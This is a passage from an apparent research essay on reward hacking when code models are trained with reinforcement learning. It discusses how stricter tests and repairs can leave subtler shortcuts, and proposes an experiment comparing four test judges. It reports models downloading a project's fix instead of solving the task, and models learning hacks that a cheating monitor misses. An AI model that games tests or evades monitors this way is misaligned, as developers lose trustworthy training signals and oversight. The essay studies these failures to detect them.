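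Repairs could also favour shortcuts that are harder to notice. If a developer blocks nine of ten shortcuts, the policy can still earn reward with the tenth, which remains because the developer missed it. Zarov and colleagues saw something like this when they removed a project's later history and some agents downloaded the fix instead. Wong and colleagues found that models trained against a monitor, a second system that looks for cheating, could learn to write reward hacks that the monitor missed.

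Stricter tests could strengthen a shortcut that they fail to catch. Suppose one of 16 programs uses such a shortcut. With weak tests, seven other programs also pass, some of them wrongly, and GRPO gives each passing program an advantage of 1.00. With stricter tests, only one other program passes, and the advantage rises to 2.65. Stricter tests remove undeserved rewards but also make the problem harder, and harder problems produced more reward hacking in Wong and colleagues' experiment. That experiment changed the problems rather than the tests, so it remains a conjecture that stricter tests would have the same effect.

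These objections don't justify leaving known flaws in place. A loophole that a program can use on every problem is more dangerous than a rare one, and the experiments show that closing it can work completely. But the objections do mean that a drop in detected reward hacks doesn't prove the model has stopped hacking. It would also make sense to add easier problems when tightening the tests, so that honest programs still earn reward regularly.

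### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared repaired and unrepaired contest tests while independently measuring reward hacking. Helff and colleagues used a suitable design, with two training runs that differed only in the judge and a separate check that counted shortcuts, but their tasks were puzzles about trains rather than contest programming.

For contest problems, the experiment could use four judges:

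| | Original strictness | Extra tests that reject wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Original false rejects | Unrepaired tests | Stricter only |
| Invalid inputs and faulty checkers repaired | Fairer only | Stricter and fairer |

Researchers would train the same starting model with each of the four judges, using the same problems, number of programs and training steps. Every judge would run in the same secure sandbox, so that only the tests differed. The researchers would decide in advance which version of each model to evaluate, rather than choosing it by each judge's own reward. Much of the material already exists, because HARDTESTS and TACO share thousands of problems, and the strengthened version of CodeContests+ builds on the original.

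The measurement has to come from outside the four judges. He and colleagues were able to run programs for AtCoder problems on official tests that the site had made available. Researchers could save samples from each training run and use such tests to find undeserved passes. People who did not know which judge was used in training would then read some of those programs and sort them into ordinary bugs, slow programs and reward hacks. This would show whether stricter tests reduce all three or mostly the first two.

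The trained models should also attempt tasks like those in Impossible-LiveCodeBench, where a pass shows that the model will cheat when honest work can't succeed. An undeserved pass on a training problem shows that the judge failed. A strict judge might allow few of these passes without making the model any less willing to cheat elsewhere.

Ten runs per judge would be a reasonable start, though the split between ten and six shows that this is barely enough for a yes-or-no outcome. Measuring the share of programs that cheat would give more information from the same runs. The more expensive runs in *Steering RL Training* cost about $60 each, so 40 similar runs would cost only about $2,400. Longer programs and larger test sets would add to that.

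A harder problem is that a small model in a secure sandbox may never discover a reward hack, as EleutherAI found with many of its flawed judges, and the four judges would then appear equally safe. The researchers could start with a model trained to imitate a few reward hacks, since a small share of them was enough to start some models cheating in Countdown-Code. They would also need to run the experiment without this step, because a judge that stops a model from hacking may not be the best at preventing it from learning to hack in the first place.
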